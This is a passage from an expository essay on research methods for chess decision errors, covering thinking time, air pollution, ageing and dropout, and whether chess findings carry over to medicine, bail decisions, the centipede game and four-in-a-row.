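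The remedy is to estimate difficulty from one set of decisions and test it on another. How to divide the data depends on the measure. If the measure is the share of players who failed in a position, the researcher can randomly split the players who faced that position into two groups, calculate difficulty from one and use it to predict errors in the other.

If a program infers difficulty from the board, the test also needs positions that were absent from training. Otherwise the program may have memorised which positions produced errors. A position and its mirror image should be in the same set, either training or test. So should positions from the same game, because two positions one move apart are nearly the same problem.

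Testing on later games is weaker than either of these. *Otter* uses separate months for training and testing, so no game appears in both sets. But it does not describe separating players the same way, and many people who played in 2024 were probably still playing in February 2025. Common openings also recur from month to month. This overlap matters less for predicting next month's games than for claiming that the model will work on new people or unfamiliar positions.

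If the same engine measures difficulty and identifies errors, its flaws can affect both, and new data will not fix the problem. This may have happened when Crafty both scored the complexity of positions and judged the world champions' moves. Researchers should use a different engine for each task, or a measure such as fragility that needs no engine.

Choosing the settings can introduce a milder form of the problem. In the Chess960 study, Barthelemy supported a Δ₀ of 10 centipawns for experts partly by showing that strong players in Lichess blitz games thought longest when the gap was about that size. A later test in the same paper used games from the same database and found that thinking time rises with the information cost. In that test, Δ₀ fell from 100 centipawns for weaker players to 10 for the strongest. The agreement would be better evidence if Δ₀ had been chosen using different players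 from those in the test.

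## Drawing causal conclusions from games nobody randomised

Once researchers have labelled errors and measured difficulty, they can look for causes. Thinking time seems easy to study because many game records show how long each player took over each move. Amateurs in the 2016 endgame study blundered more often on the moves they spent longer on, though slow moves should be better if more thinking reduces error. A later study of professionals found a similar pattern.

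### Slow moves are worse moves

In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 face-to-face games between professionals rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first fifteen moves in every game, ran Stockfish 17 to a depth of 22, and recorded whether the player chose the engine's top-ranked move.

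They compared moves by the same player in the same game. Their method, a fixed-effects regression, subtracts the player's average for that game from every measurement:

*y_ij* − *ȳ_j* = *b*(*t_ij* − *t̄_j*) + other terms.

Here *y_ij* is 1 if the player found the engine's move on decision *i* of game *j* and 0 if not, *t_ij* is the minutes spent, and the bars mark averages over the game. The slope *b* is the change in the chance of finding the engine's move with each extra minute. Anything constant throughout the game drops out, including the player's skill, the opponent and a bad night's sleep. Sunde and colleagues also adjusted for the move number and for whether the player stood more than half a pawn better or worse.

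| Time control | Moves | Slope per minute | Slope with further controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 80,633 | −0.023 | −0.018 |
| Rapid | 62,825 | −0.134 | −0.108 |
| Blitz | 73,945 | −0.666 | −0.550 |

The analysis also controls for the time left on the clock, the number of positions the engine had to search, and the evaluation gap between the two best moves. A minute is a much larger share of a blitz game, where players typically started with three minutes, than of a classical game, where they had at least two hours. With the controls included, an extra five minutes in classical chess, 50 seconds in rapid or 10 seconds in blitz is associated with a drop of about nine percentage points.

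When Sunde and colleagues sorted the moves into ten equal groups by thinking time, the chance of finding the best move fell steadily from the fastest group to the slowest. It also fell in middle games and endgames, in good and bad positions, and after they removed moves that followed a capture or a check, so instant recaptures don't explain the pattern. The result was similar when they measured how much worse each move was than the best one, instead of whether it was the best.

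### Why thinking could still help

Players decide how long to think, and they think longer when they are unsure. This can make slow moves worse even if thinking always helps. Suppose a player meets equal numbers of clear and confusing positions, with these chances of finding the best move:

| Position | After one minute | After five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 85% |
| Confusing | 35% | 50% |

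The player spends one minute on 90% of the clear positions and five minutes on the other 10%, but one minute on only 10% of the confusing positions and five minutes on the other 90%. The player finds the best move in 75.5% of the one-minute positions and only 53.5% of the five-minute positions, even though the extra four minutes help in both clear and confusing positions.

In a regression, the measured slope is roughly

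*b* = β + γδ,

where β is the true effect of an extra minute, γ is the effect of one unit of unmeasured difficulty on the chance of finding the best move, and δ is how much that difficulty rises with each minute of thought. Difficulty lowers the chance, so γ is negative, and δ is positive because players think longer when a position is hard for them. In classical chess, a true benefit of 0.01 per minute would appear as −0.018 if γδ were −0.028. The games reveal only the sum.

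The controls adjust for difficulty only to the extent that they measure it. Adding them shrank the slopes by about a fifth. Sunde and colleagues also tried other measures, such as the depth at which the engine first found its move and how close Maia's choice came to the best one, and the slope stayed about the same. But no measure computed from the board alone can capture how a position can be hard for one player and easy for another of equal strength, depending on what they have studied.

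Sunde and colleagues explain their result with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. In the simplest versions, the person knows from the start how far apart the options are in value and only has to learn which is better. Chess players don't know this difference in advance, so Sunde and colleagues prefer a version in which the evaluations are uncertain.

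In that version, a player who receives clear signals soon settles on a move and is usually right. A player whose signals are weak or contradictory keeps thinking, and may eventually choose without much confidence. More thought adds information to any single decision, but the decisions that take longest are mostly those where information was hard to get. Theoretical work that Sunde and colleagues cite shows that slow decisions are worse on average, provided the person's initial beliefs are right on average.

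The model fits the data, but the study doesn't measure how clear a position seemed to the player, so it can't rule out that some players overthink and reject good moves. Sunde and colleagues cite separate research suggesting that weaker players are more likely to overthink, although the slope did not vary systematically with strength in their own sample of professionals.

### When someone else sets the time

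Thinking time is more informative when it varies for reasons other than the player's own doubts. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes a 2012 laboratory experiment in which Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes per position to find the best move while thinking aloud, then compared the first move each player mentioned with the move the player finally chose. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836.

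The first idea and the final move came from the same person looking at the same position, so neither skill nor difficulty can explain a difference between them. In both groups the final moves were better, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions and 22% in difficult ones. For the weaker players, the figures were 50% and 25%.

Everyone had the same five minutes, so the experiment shows that choices improve as people think, but not how the players would have done with a one-minute limit. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) note in *Intuition in chess* that players usually take a couple of minutes to get their bearings before they name a move, with an average of 3.1 minutes in de Groot's sessions. The first move mentioned may therefore already reflect a good deal of thought, in which case the comparison understates the benefit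 of the full five minutes.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, controlled the first seconds of thinking more tightly. They showed four positions to 92 players from the German federation's mailing list. Each player had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives, and four more minutes to make a final choice. The share of optimal moves rose from 7% to 13%, and experts' average rating of the moves rose from 2.32 to 2.93. The ratings improved more in tactical positions (2.22 to 3.11) than in strategic ones (2.41 to 2.75).

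Raab and colleagues write that intuitive choices were not worse than deliberate ones, but these averages suggest they were. The cause of the improvement is unclear because the quick choice always came first, so players may have gained from a second attempt or from listing alternatives as well as from the extra time. They also took part through an online survey, and anyone tempted to consult an engine had a better opportunity in four minutes than in 15 seconds. A cleaner experiment would supervise the players and randomly give each one 15 seconds on some positions and five minutes on others, with no position repeated.

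There is little experimental evidence on the strongest players. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy et al., 2022) reports the original version of this experiment, which had 34 players. Time pressure lowered move quality for most players but not for the highest-rated group. That group had only about ten people, who saw four positions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

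An older experiment by Calderwood and colleagues found that three masters played as well in blitz as in slower games, while three weaker players got worse. But the expert grading the moves gave the two groups similar grades even in the slower games, which the masters should have won almost every time. If the grades didn't reflect such a large difference in skill, they could also have failed to reflect a decline in the masters' play.

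Vidulich and Tsang provide better evidence on elite players. They studied 20 grandmasters who played in both the slow tournament and the blitz event at Wijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands, in 1998 and 1999. They kept only pairs of opponents with a usable game at each speed, which left 104 pairs of games. Players had an average of three minutes per move in the slow games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. Vidulich and Tsang call any move that the engine Fritz 9 rated below its first choice a blunder.

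| | Slow games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves below the engine's first choice | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of these errors (pawns) | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss over all moves (pawns) | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Average loss was higher in blitz for 18 of the 20 players. The organisers set the time controls, so the players' doubts about particular positions can't explain this. Some of the difference could still come from the blitz games reaching different positions, or from players caring less about a side event.

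Vidulich and Tsang also analysed 11 world championship matches in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. From move 21 onwards, moves made in under a minute were generally better than slower ones, as Sunde and colleagues would expect. The exception was moves 36 to 40, just before the time limit, when average loss on fast moves rose sharply. Among all fast moves, those made with five minutes or less remaining were also worse than the rest. The relationship between speed and move quality therefore depended on whether players could have taken longer.

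After move 40, the players received another hour, slowed down and made smaller errors. This is consistent with extra time helping, although the later figures include only games that lasted beyond move 40.

Some studies show that skill matters even at high speed, but not how much time pressure adds to players' errors. Chassy and colleagues gave 63 players, including some of the best in the world, five seconds to look at each position and then asked them to judge which side stood better. Skill accounted for 44% of the variation in how wrong the players were. Strong players clearly grasp a lot at a glance, but everyone had the same five seconds, so the experiment can't show what they would have gained from five minutes. Burns reported in 2004 that players' rankings in blitz largely match their rankings in slower chess, but the rankings would still match if every player made twice as many errors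 in blitz.

### Where players spend their time

If long thinks mark hard decisions, players must have some way of telling which decisions deserve the time. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this on more than 12 million Lichess games. They estimated how much a player could gain by looking deeper in each position:

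benefit = *U*(best move) − *U*(first impression),

where *U* is the chance of winning implied by a Stockfish search to depth 15. For the first impression they used the move Stockfish prefers at depth 1. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero. If the first impression leaves a 20% chance of winning and the best move leaves 60%, the benefit is 0.4.

Players thought longer when the benefit was larger. As the benefit increased from zero to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was somewhat stronger among higher-rated players. It also held when Russek and colleagues replaced the depth-1 move with the choice of a model trained to imitate lower-rated players, so it doesn't depend on Stockfish's depth-1 move matching an expert's first impression.

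Players can't know how much thinking will help before they do it. Russek and colleagues therefore calculated an expected benefit, which treats the values of five candidate moves as uncertain and averages the gain over their possible values. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the true benefit did. Even when the first impression was correct and the true benefit was zero, players thought longer if another move could plausibly have been better. Some long thinks therefore only confirm the player's first idea, and comparing first and final moves would make them look useless.

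These results support Sunde and colleagues' explanation for slow moves. Players spend more time where a first impression is likely to mislead them, which is also where they are likely to err. Russek and colleagues don't show directly that the extra seconds led people to better moves, because they used an engine to estimate what deeper thought could achieve.

Time also has a cost, since a second spent now is unavailable later. To measure it, Russek and colleagues calculated *V*(*T*, *U*), the share of games won by players with *T* seconds left and a position worth *U*. Spending Δ*T* seconds to improve the position by Δ*U* is worthwhile if

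*V*(*T* − Δ*T*, *U* + Δ*U*) ≥ *V*(*T*, *U*).

Losing a given amount of clock time reduced a player's chance of winning by an amount that depended on how much time the player had left, and the reduction was disproportionately larger for long thinks than for short ones. A long think can therefore improve the current move and still lower the player's chance of winning. Players adjusted their thinking time to this pattern only roughly. They moved slowest with an intermediate amount of time left, whereas the pattern implies that they should speed up steadily as the clock runs down.

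The estimated effect of having less clock time on a player's chance of winning has the same weakness as other comparisons between recorded games. Players may be short of time because they found the game difficult, and they might win less often even with more time. Russek and colleagues reduced a related problem by using only moves where the opponent had plenty of time.

The experiments and the recorded games are compatible. More thinking usually improves a given player's move in a given position, most clearly when the position is hard. But across positions, a long think is a sign that the player is struggling and is more likely to err. A researcher can therefore use thinking time to predict errors, but telling players to move faster for that reason would probably make their moves worse.

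Researchers do not yet know how much an extra minute helps a player in a real game. An online chess site could estimate this by adding a few seconds to randomly chosen players' clocks. If the bonus made players think two seconds longer on the next move and lowered their error rate from 5.0% to 4.8%, the estimated benefit would be 0.2/2, or 0.1 percentage points per second of thought. This calculation assumes that the bonus reduces errors only by making players think longer. If having more time also reduced errors by making players calmer, the estimate would be too high.

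### Openings, opponents and risks

Players choose much else besides their thinking time, including their openings. Suppose a researcher finds that people err more in sharp openings, where both sides attack early. Those openings may be harder, or they may attract careless players. Comparing each player's sharp games with their quiet ones removes the effect of lasting differences between players. It doesn't remove differences in the circumstances of each game, since a player may choose sharp openings mainly against weaker opponents or when feeling confident.

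Comparing different people in the same position is also unreliable, because they may have reached it for different reasons. Using separate groups of accounts solves only part of this problem. Park looked at games from June 2026 in which neither account had appeared in the October 2025 data. The earlier imbalances predicted the new ones with a slope of 1.01, so they were about as large on average among the new accounts. But the new accounts may belong to people who learned the same openings from the same books and videos, which is why Park's planned experiment assigns positions at random.

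Opponents can distort comparisons too. Many tournaments pair players who have similar scores, so a player in good form soon meets stronger opposition. If those opponents set harder problems, good form could seem to cause errors. Sunde and colleagues avoid this by comparing moves within one game, and Vidulich and Tsang avoid it by matching opponents across two events. Neither method holds the opponent's behaviour constant. An opponent who notices that a player is short of time may complicate the position, and part of the apparent effect of time pressure would then come from the opponent's choice.

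Risk-taking is harder to adjust for because game records don't show what the player intended. A player who must win the last round may choose a complicated line and make more errors without thinking any less clearly. Caution can bias the results in the other direction. Sunde and colleagues cite research showing that professionals choose less risky moves under time pressure, which may lead to easier decisions later and hide some of the harm time pressure does. A researcher can adjust for the tournament standings and the current evaluation, but players with the same score and position may still want different things, so giving people fixed positions and a clear goal is more reliable.

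### Earlier errors create later positions

A cause that affects one move can also change the decisions that follow. Suppose a brief noise raises the chance of an error on move 20 from 5% to 10%. A player who errs there has a harder position and errs on 15% of the next ten moves, while a player who doesn't err there errs on 5% of them. Without the noise, the expected number of errors from move 20 to move 30 is

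0.05 + 10 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.15) = 0.60.

Suppose a noise during one move raises a player's average number of errors per game from 0.60 to 0.70, and half of the extra errors come later in the game. If a researcher adjusts for the difficulty of each position, those later errors seem unrelated to the noise. This adjustment is right for testing whether noise impairs thinking at the time, but it underestimates the total harm the noise did.

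Adjusting for the position can also make groups less comparable. If tired players usually get into trouble early, a tired player who has a good position at move 30 is probably stronger than average or facing a weak opponent. Comparing tired and rested players only in good positions could then make tiredness look harmless.

If a cause starts at a known moment, a researcher can look at the first decision after that moment, before the cause can alter the position. Counting all errors from that moment to the end of the game gives the total effect. Thinking time has no such starting point because players adjust it on every move. Sunde and colleagues found that their slope hardly changed when they added the quality and duration of earlier moves, but this adjusts only for the parts of the game's history that they measured.

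### Events outside the players' control

Sometimes an outside event changes the conditions of play without anyone choosing it. Künn, Palacios and Pestel (2023), in *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making*, used day-to-day changes in air pollution. They put three sensors in the playing hall of a German club that held a seven-round tournament each year from 2017 to 2019. The sensors measured PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that can pass from the lungs into the blood. The study covered 121 players and 609 games, and used Stockfish to evaluate more than 30,000 moves.

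Künn and colleagues compared the same player's moves on days with cleaner and dirtier air, keeping the hall, weekday and time of day the same. They adjusted for temperature, humidity and noise. An increase of 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre raised the chance of a meaningful error by 2.1 percentage points, or 26.3% of the average rate, which implies a rise from about 8% of moves to about 10%. The effect was largest shortly before the time limit at move 40, and weaker players were most affected when time was short.

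The players couldn't choose the air they breathed, and comparing each player with themselves removes lasting differences in skill. The main weakness is the small number of days. Three tournaments of seven rounds give only 21 rounds, and everyone in the hall breathed much the same air during each round. If something else happened to make players worse on a few of the dirtiest days, averaging over 30,000 moves would not remove its effect.

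Künn and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on games from Germany's top league between 2003 and 2019, using outdoor pollution near each venue. These games came from many more places and days, and the players were much stronger. Errors again rose with pollution, especially as the time limit approached.

The apparent effect of pollution could still come from something else, such as traffic jams that leave players stressed before the game, but adjusting for congestion did not change the result. Künn and colleagues also used wind direction as an instrumental variable, which shifts the suspected cause but should affect the outcome in no other way. Wind direction changes how much pollution reaches a venue, regardless of how the players' day is going. If a change of wind raises pollution by 5 micrograms and the error rate by 1 percentage point, the implied effect is 1/5, or 0.2 percentage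 points per microgram.

The estimates from this method showed the same pattern. They would be biased if wind direction affected players in another way, for example by bringing muggy weather, so adjusting for weather still matters. But the analyses based on indoor readings, league games and wind have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes a real effect of pollution much more likely.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought a more abrupt change, when governments banned face-to-face tournaments and organisers moved them online. *Cognitive Performance in Remote Work* (Künn, Seel and Zegners, 2022) compared the quality of moves in the two settings and found that players performed significantly worse online, though the effect shrank over time. An earlier version, *Cognitive Performance in the Home Office* (Künn, Seel and Zegners, 2020), compared each player's online games with their own face-to-face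 games, so a change in who took part can't easily explain the result.

The ban on face-to-face play was outside the players' control, but it meant that they played on a screen, at home, without an opponent in the room, and during a pandemic. Because the ban applied so widely, it is hard to find similar professionals who kept playing face to face for comparison. The drop in quality is good evidence that these changes together made play worse, but weaker evidence that playing from home was responsible. The effect may have shrunk because players got used to playing online, or because the rest of their lives became less disrupted. To separate the effect of being at home from that of using a screen, an organiser could randomly assign players to play some rounds from home and others on a computer in the tournament hall.

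### Age and the players who stop

Researchers can't assign people an age, so studies of ageing have to follow careers. Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020) describes a study by Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners that used Stockfish 8 to judge moves from more than 24,000 professional games played over more than a century. They left out moves that players had probably memorised. Performance rose in youth and fell later in life. It also improved over the twentieth century, more steeply in the 1990s.

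Following the same people removes lasting differences between them, and the engine applies one standard to games a century apart. But a player who gets a year older also lives through another year of better books, computers and opponents. Since

age = year of the game − year of birth,

a steady trend in one of these can look like trends in the other two. If professionals in general improve by one point a year and ageing costs each player half a point, a player followed over time gains half a point a year and seems to benefit from getting older. The hump is more informative than the slope, because a steady improvement in chess can't by itself make players rise and then fall. Its peak is less certain, since a steady rise in standards would push the peak to a later age.

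People also choose when to stop. Imagine 100 professionals aged 50, half of whom will lose 2 points of accuracy by the age of 60 and half 10 points. The average loss is 6 points. If 40 of the faster decliners retire, the 60 players who remain lose an average of only

(50 × 2 + 10 × 10) / 60 = 3.3 points.

Comparing players with their younger selves doesn't solve this, because 3.3 is already an average of changes within individuals, and the people who declined most have left the data. A similar problem can affect the young end of the curve, where only unusually talented children play at professional level.

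A researcher can check whether dropout biases the measured decline with age by comparing players who are about to quit with players of the same age who continue. If those who quit were already declining faster, the measured decline in old age is too gentle. The researcher can then recalculate the curve as if they had kept playing and declined at the same rate, and report both versions. A large gap between the two curves would mean that the results depend heavily on who kept playing.

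## Judging whether chess findings hold for other decisions

Collins (2016) wrote in the magazine article *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* that the 2016 endgame study "raises questions well beyond the domain of chess." Anderson and colleagues, who conducted the study, had asked whether a doctor's experience or the difficulty of the case better predicts a wrong diagnosis, and how the risk from inexperienced or distracted drivers compares with the risk from dangerous roads. But they had no data on doctors or drivers, and they wrote that their results applied only to chess.

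The similarities that matter between chess and another setting depend on the claim. If the claim is about people, such as "experts overlook alternatives once they have a good idea", chess players must resemble the other experts in the relevant way. If it is about a kind of task, such as "errors rise sharply just before a deadline", the other task must share the features that cause the effect. Sometimes only the method carries over. For example, a hospital could train a program to predict which cases its doctors will get wrong and find that, unlike in chess, experience matters more than difficulty.

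In *Cognitive Performance in Competitive Environments*, González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta (2016) studied chess matches in which two players meet an even number of times and alternate colours. White has an advantage, and chance decides who plays White first, so one player is more likely to take an early lead through luck alone. They connect these matches to competition for promotion and to test taking. The comparison is reasonable when rivals for a promotion can see who is ahead, but weaker for exams, because students usually don't know each other's marks until the exam is over.

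### What is unusual about chess

Both chess players see the whole position, so a player who errs has failed to work something out or to remember it. A doctor may also err because a test result hasn't arrived or the patient forgot to mention a symptom. Chess can't show how well people decide what information to collect.

The rules of chess also fix the options, and a server records each choice immediately. Anderson and colleagues needed the full list of legal moves to calculate blunder potential, the share of those moves that are blunders. A doctor in an emergency department can order a test, ask another question, call a colleague or wait an hour, and nobody can list every option or say what share are wrong. A researcher studying those decisions would need a different measure of difficulty before testing whether difficulty predicts errors better than skill does.

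Chess players face an opponent who is trying to make them go wrong, so chess is more like a negotiation or a lawsuit than a medical diagnosis. They also get a result soon after their decisions and can check their moves with an engine, which gives them many chances to correct bad habits. A judge without such feedback could keep a bad habit for a whole career.

Finally, players chose chess and kept playing it. People who dislike calculating, or who can't bear to lose, tend to quit. *Gender, competition, and performance* (Backus, Cubel and colleagues, 2023) describes tournament chess as male-dominated and reports that the gender mix of a game affects how people play. An error rate from such tournaments may not hold even for other groups of chess players.

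### When the right answer is missing

Decisions about bail and heart attacks are hard for experienced people, as a model system requires, but they only partly meet the other two requirements. Courts and hospitals keep records of many decisions, but the records leave out much of what the judge or doctor saw. It is even harder to establish which decisions were right.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. The court can later learn whether a released defendant returned for trial or committed another crime, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Heart attack testing has a similar gap, because a doctor who sends a patient home untested doesn't learn what the test would have found. The cases with missing outcomes are not a random sample, because judges and doctors selected them.

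Suppose 100 patients have identical medical records. The doctor tests the 50 who look ill and finds a blocked artery in 15 of them, or 30%. The other 50 look well, and only two have a blockage. A program that learns from the tested patients will estimate a 30% risk for all 100. A researcher who trusted that estimate would count all 50 decisions not to test as mistakes, although 48 of those patients had no blockage. Tablebases avoid this problem because they use the same complete position that the player saw.

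Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the endgame study, and Ziad Obermeyer later tackled the problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2023). They trained a program to estimate patients' risk of a heart attack and looked for doctors' decisions that did not match the estimated risk. They then used the patients' later health to judge whether the doctors had made a mistake or had known something the program didn't.

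Needless tests are the easier mistake to check, because every patient in the comparison has a test result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested patients whose risk was predictably low, and that these patients did not benefit.

For untested patients, Mullainathan and Obermeyer had to look for later harm. Some patients whom the program rated as high-risk went home untested and then had serious heart problems or died. This suggests that doctors also tested too few people, but some of these patients might have died even with a test. The researchers therefore compared hospital shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. If high-testing shifts tested 10 percentage points more of the high-risk patients, and 0.5 percentage points fewer of those patients died, then 100 extra tests would prevent about five deaths, provided the shifts were otherwise alike. The real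 comparison supported both findings.

A financial incentive to test would explain overtesting, and pressure to save money would explain undertesting, but neither easily explains both. Mullainathan and Obermeyer concluded that the doctors were misjudging risk. They also found some evidence that doctors consider too few factors and give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

This design deals with the missing outcomes well, but it works only for groups of decisions. Researchers can use it to show that doctors should test more patients of a certain kind, but not that a particular decision was wrong, as they can with a tablebase in chess. They therefore can't do some of the most useful chess analyses, such as finding individual problems on which stronger players do worse.

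Researchers studying bail can use differences between judges to test whether a program would choose better than a judge. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a stricter judge releases 80. The researcher has a program choose the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. The lenient judge released the other 80, so the researcher can find out what they did. If 12 of them committed another crime, compared with 16 of the strict judge's 80, the program chose better than the strict judge. This method can't test a policy more lenient than the lenient judge's, because nobody knows what the 10 defendants that judge detained would have done if released.

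*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops its own method for studying judges who can override a program's recommendation, and finds that 90% of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it.

Even complete data on outcomes would not show whether a bail decision was right. Releasing someone with a 5% risk of reoffending isn't necessarily a mistake, even if that person reoffends. Judges may also disagree about how much jail time is worth imposing to prevent a theft. In chess, the rules define a win, and a position's minimax value doesn't depend on luck.

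### Do chess players reason the same way in other games?

Economists have directly tested whether chess players carry their reasoning over to an unfamiliar task, the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. The total money doubles with each pass, and the player who stops takes the larger share.

| The game stops at | Who decides | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
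|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Player 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Turn 2 | Player 2 | $2 | $8 |
| Turn 3 | Player 1 | $16 | $4 |
| Turn 4 | Player 2 | $8 | $32 |
| Turn 5 | Player 1 | $64 | $16 |
| Turn 6 | Player 2 | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

At turn 6, player 2 earns $128 by stopping and $64 by passing. If player 1 expects player 2 to stop there, player 1 does better by stopping at turn 5 and taking $64 instead of $32. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier turn leads player 1 to stop immediately and take $4. This is called backward induction, and it is similar to how a program builds a tablebase by working back from checkmate.

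In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play the centipede game, and 69% of them stopped at once. A causal-methods teaching page that uses their data, *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), covers 211 pairs at Spanish tournaments. All 26 grandmasters who moved first stopped immediately, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters (the next title down). Only 7.5% of students did so.

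Palacios-Huerta and Volij also ran a laboratory experiment in which people played ten rounds of the game. Chess players facing each other soon settled on ending the game immediately, while students facing each other did not. But when students faced chess players, games ended immediately about ten times as often as when students faced each other. People's choices therefore seem to depend partly on what they expect the other player to do.

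In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) followed the design of the tournament experiment as closely as they could and got nearly the opposite result.

| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Tournaments in Spain | Two open tournaments in the United States, 2008 |
| Pairs who played | 211 | 102 |
| First players who stopped at once | 69% | 3.9% |
| Grandmasters who stopped at once | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |

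Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. Levitt and colleagues also had each pair play two number games, but those games don't explain it either, because only 1.9% of the pairs who played the centipede game first stopped immediately.

Expectations may explain part of the difference. Suppose player 1 cares only about money and plans to stop at turn 3. If *q* is the chance that player 2 passes at turn 2, passing at turn 1 earns an average of

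2(1 − *q*) + 16*q* = 2 + 14*q* dollars.

This is more than $4 whenever *q* is above 1/7. A player who can reason perfectly should therefore pass at turn 1 unless at least six in seven opponents would stop at turn 2. In the American experiment, only about one game in ten ended at turn 2, and first players who passed at turn 1 earned an average of $44.85, compared with the $4 they would have earned by stopping.

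The Spanish players knew that their opponents played chess. The American players sat in separate rooms and didn't know who their opponents were, although they probably assumed they were playing other tournament players. Some may have been less sure that their opponents would stop, but this small difference seems unlikely to account for the whole gap.

Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating. Players sometimes agree on a draw before a game when it suits both, or agree to split the prize money 60–40 to reduce their risk. One grandmaster said he passed because he considered his opponent a friend he could trust. This could explain the conflict between the studies only if such habits were less common, or mattered less, among the players in Spain. Generosity probably did affect some choices. At turn 6, a player can see that stopping pays more without thinking ahead,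 yet 37% of the American players who reached that turn passed and gave up $64.

The centipede game is a poor test of reasoning because the best choice depends on what the other player will do. The number games don't have this problem. In "race to 100", players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. If each number must be from 1 to 9, the second player can always win by answering *x* with 10 − *x*, making the total 10, 20, 30 and so on. If numbers from 1 to 10 are allowed, the first player can win by starting with 1 and then answering *x* with 11 − *x*, reaching 12, 23, 34 and eventually 100. As in a chess endgame, every position has a minimax value, so a researcher can identify errors without knowing what the players believed.

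In the 1-to-9 version, 57.3% of pairs had a player who reached 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. In the 1-to-10 version, 12.6% had a player who started with 1 and played perfectly. Both versions require the same reasoning, but multiples of ten are easier to notice. Playing the 1-to-9 version first helped somewhat. Nearly 30% of pairs then solved the 1-to-10 version by the time the total reached 12, about twice the usual rate.

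Fifteen players made no errors in either number game. Ten of them could have stopped the centipede game at turn 1, but all ten passed. Players who failed to solve either number game until the last step passed about as often. Levitt and colleagues concluded that passing in the centipede game is not evidence that someone can't reason backwards.

These experiments give little reason to expect chess skill to help with every problem that requires looking ahead. One plausible reason, given in ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, which describes a number-guessing game, is that strong players have memorised many chess patterns, which wouldn't help much in a different game. Findings about chess errors may still generalise. For example, a grandmaster might play race to 100 no better than a nurse, but time pressure could make both of them worse at their own work.

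### Go and four-in-a-row

Researchers can test a chess finding by looking for it in another game, such as Go. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board with 19 lines in each direction and try to surround the most territory. The game is hard even for professionals, online servers store plenty of games, and programs play much better than people, so they can judge the moves. However, researchers have few exact answers because a Go board usually fills up during play, whereas captures in chess leave small endings that a tablebase can cover. Researchers therefore nearly always rely on an engine's estimate to identify errors in Go, although the engine can give its estimate in points of territory, which are easier to interpret than centipawns.

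In *GO figure*, Baghestanian and Frey (2016) also tested professional Go players in the centipede game and other games, each played only once. They measured strategic and analytic reasoning separately and argued that these are distinct skills. If the two skills affect choices in the centipede game differently, two groups of chess players with similar ratings could still play it quite differently.

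van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chose a simpler game so that they could model how each person thinks. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, roughly a third of the number of legal eight-piece chess positions. The researchers could compute the minimax value of positions for their experiments.

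Their model scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, then looks ahead along the most promising line and drops moves that look bad. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and sometimes leaves out a pattern. The researchers fitted the model separately to 40 people, using about 137 moves from each, and it correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves they had not used for fitting. The chess model Otter predicts a larger share of moves but does not distinguish failures to look ahead from lapses of attention.

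In another experiment, 30 people practised for five sessions and gained about 90 rating points. According to the model, 36 of these points came from planning further ahead and 46 from overlooking less. This is compatible with de Groot's finding about grandmasters if planning depth grows early and then levels off, as Charness suggested.

Extra time had a different effect than in most chess studies. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to have 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, people planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns. The experiment was small and covered a narrow range of time limits, so it doesn't show that time is unimportant in this game. But it is a reason not to assume that the same amount of extra time will help equally in different tasks.

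van Opheusden and colleagues then checked their findings outside the laboratory. A mobile app company gave them data from its own version of the game, which had 1.2 million users. They analysed 1,000 randomly chosen users who had played at least 100 games. These players also learned to plan further ahead and overlook less. Unlike the laboratory group, they became better at judging which patterns were valuable, probably because they were worse at it to begin with. Part of the laboratory result therefore failed to carry over even to other people playing almost the same game.

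Four-in-a-row is easy to teach to people who would never take up chess. Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues used it with people aged 8 to 25 in *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning*. Researchers could teach it to doctors or judges too. But few people have practised it for years, so it can't replace chess in studies of long experience.

| Source of decisions | Many instances with full context | Hard even for experts | Correctness an algorithm can compute |
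|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Met | Met | Exact in small endings, estimated elsewhere |
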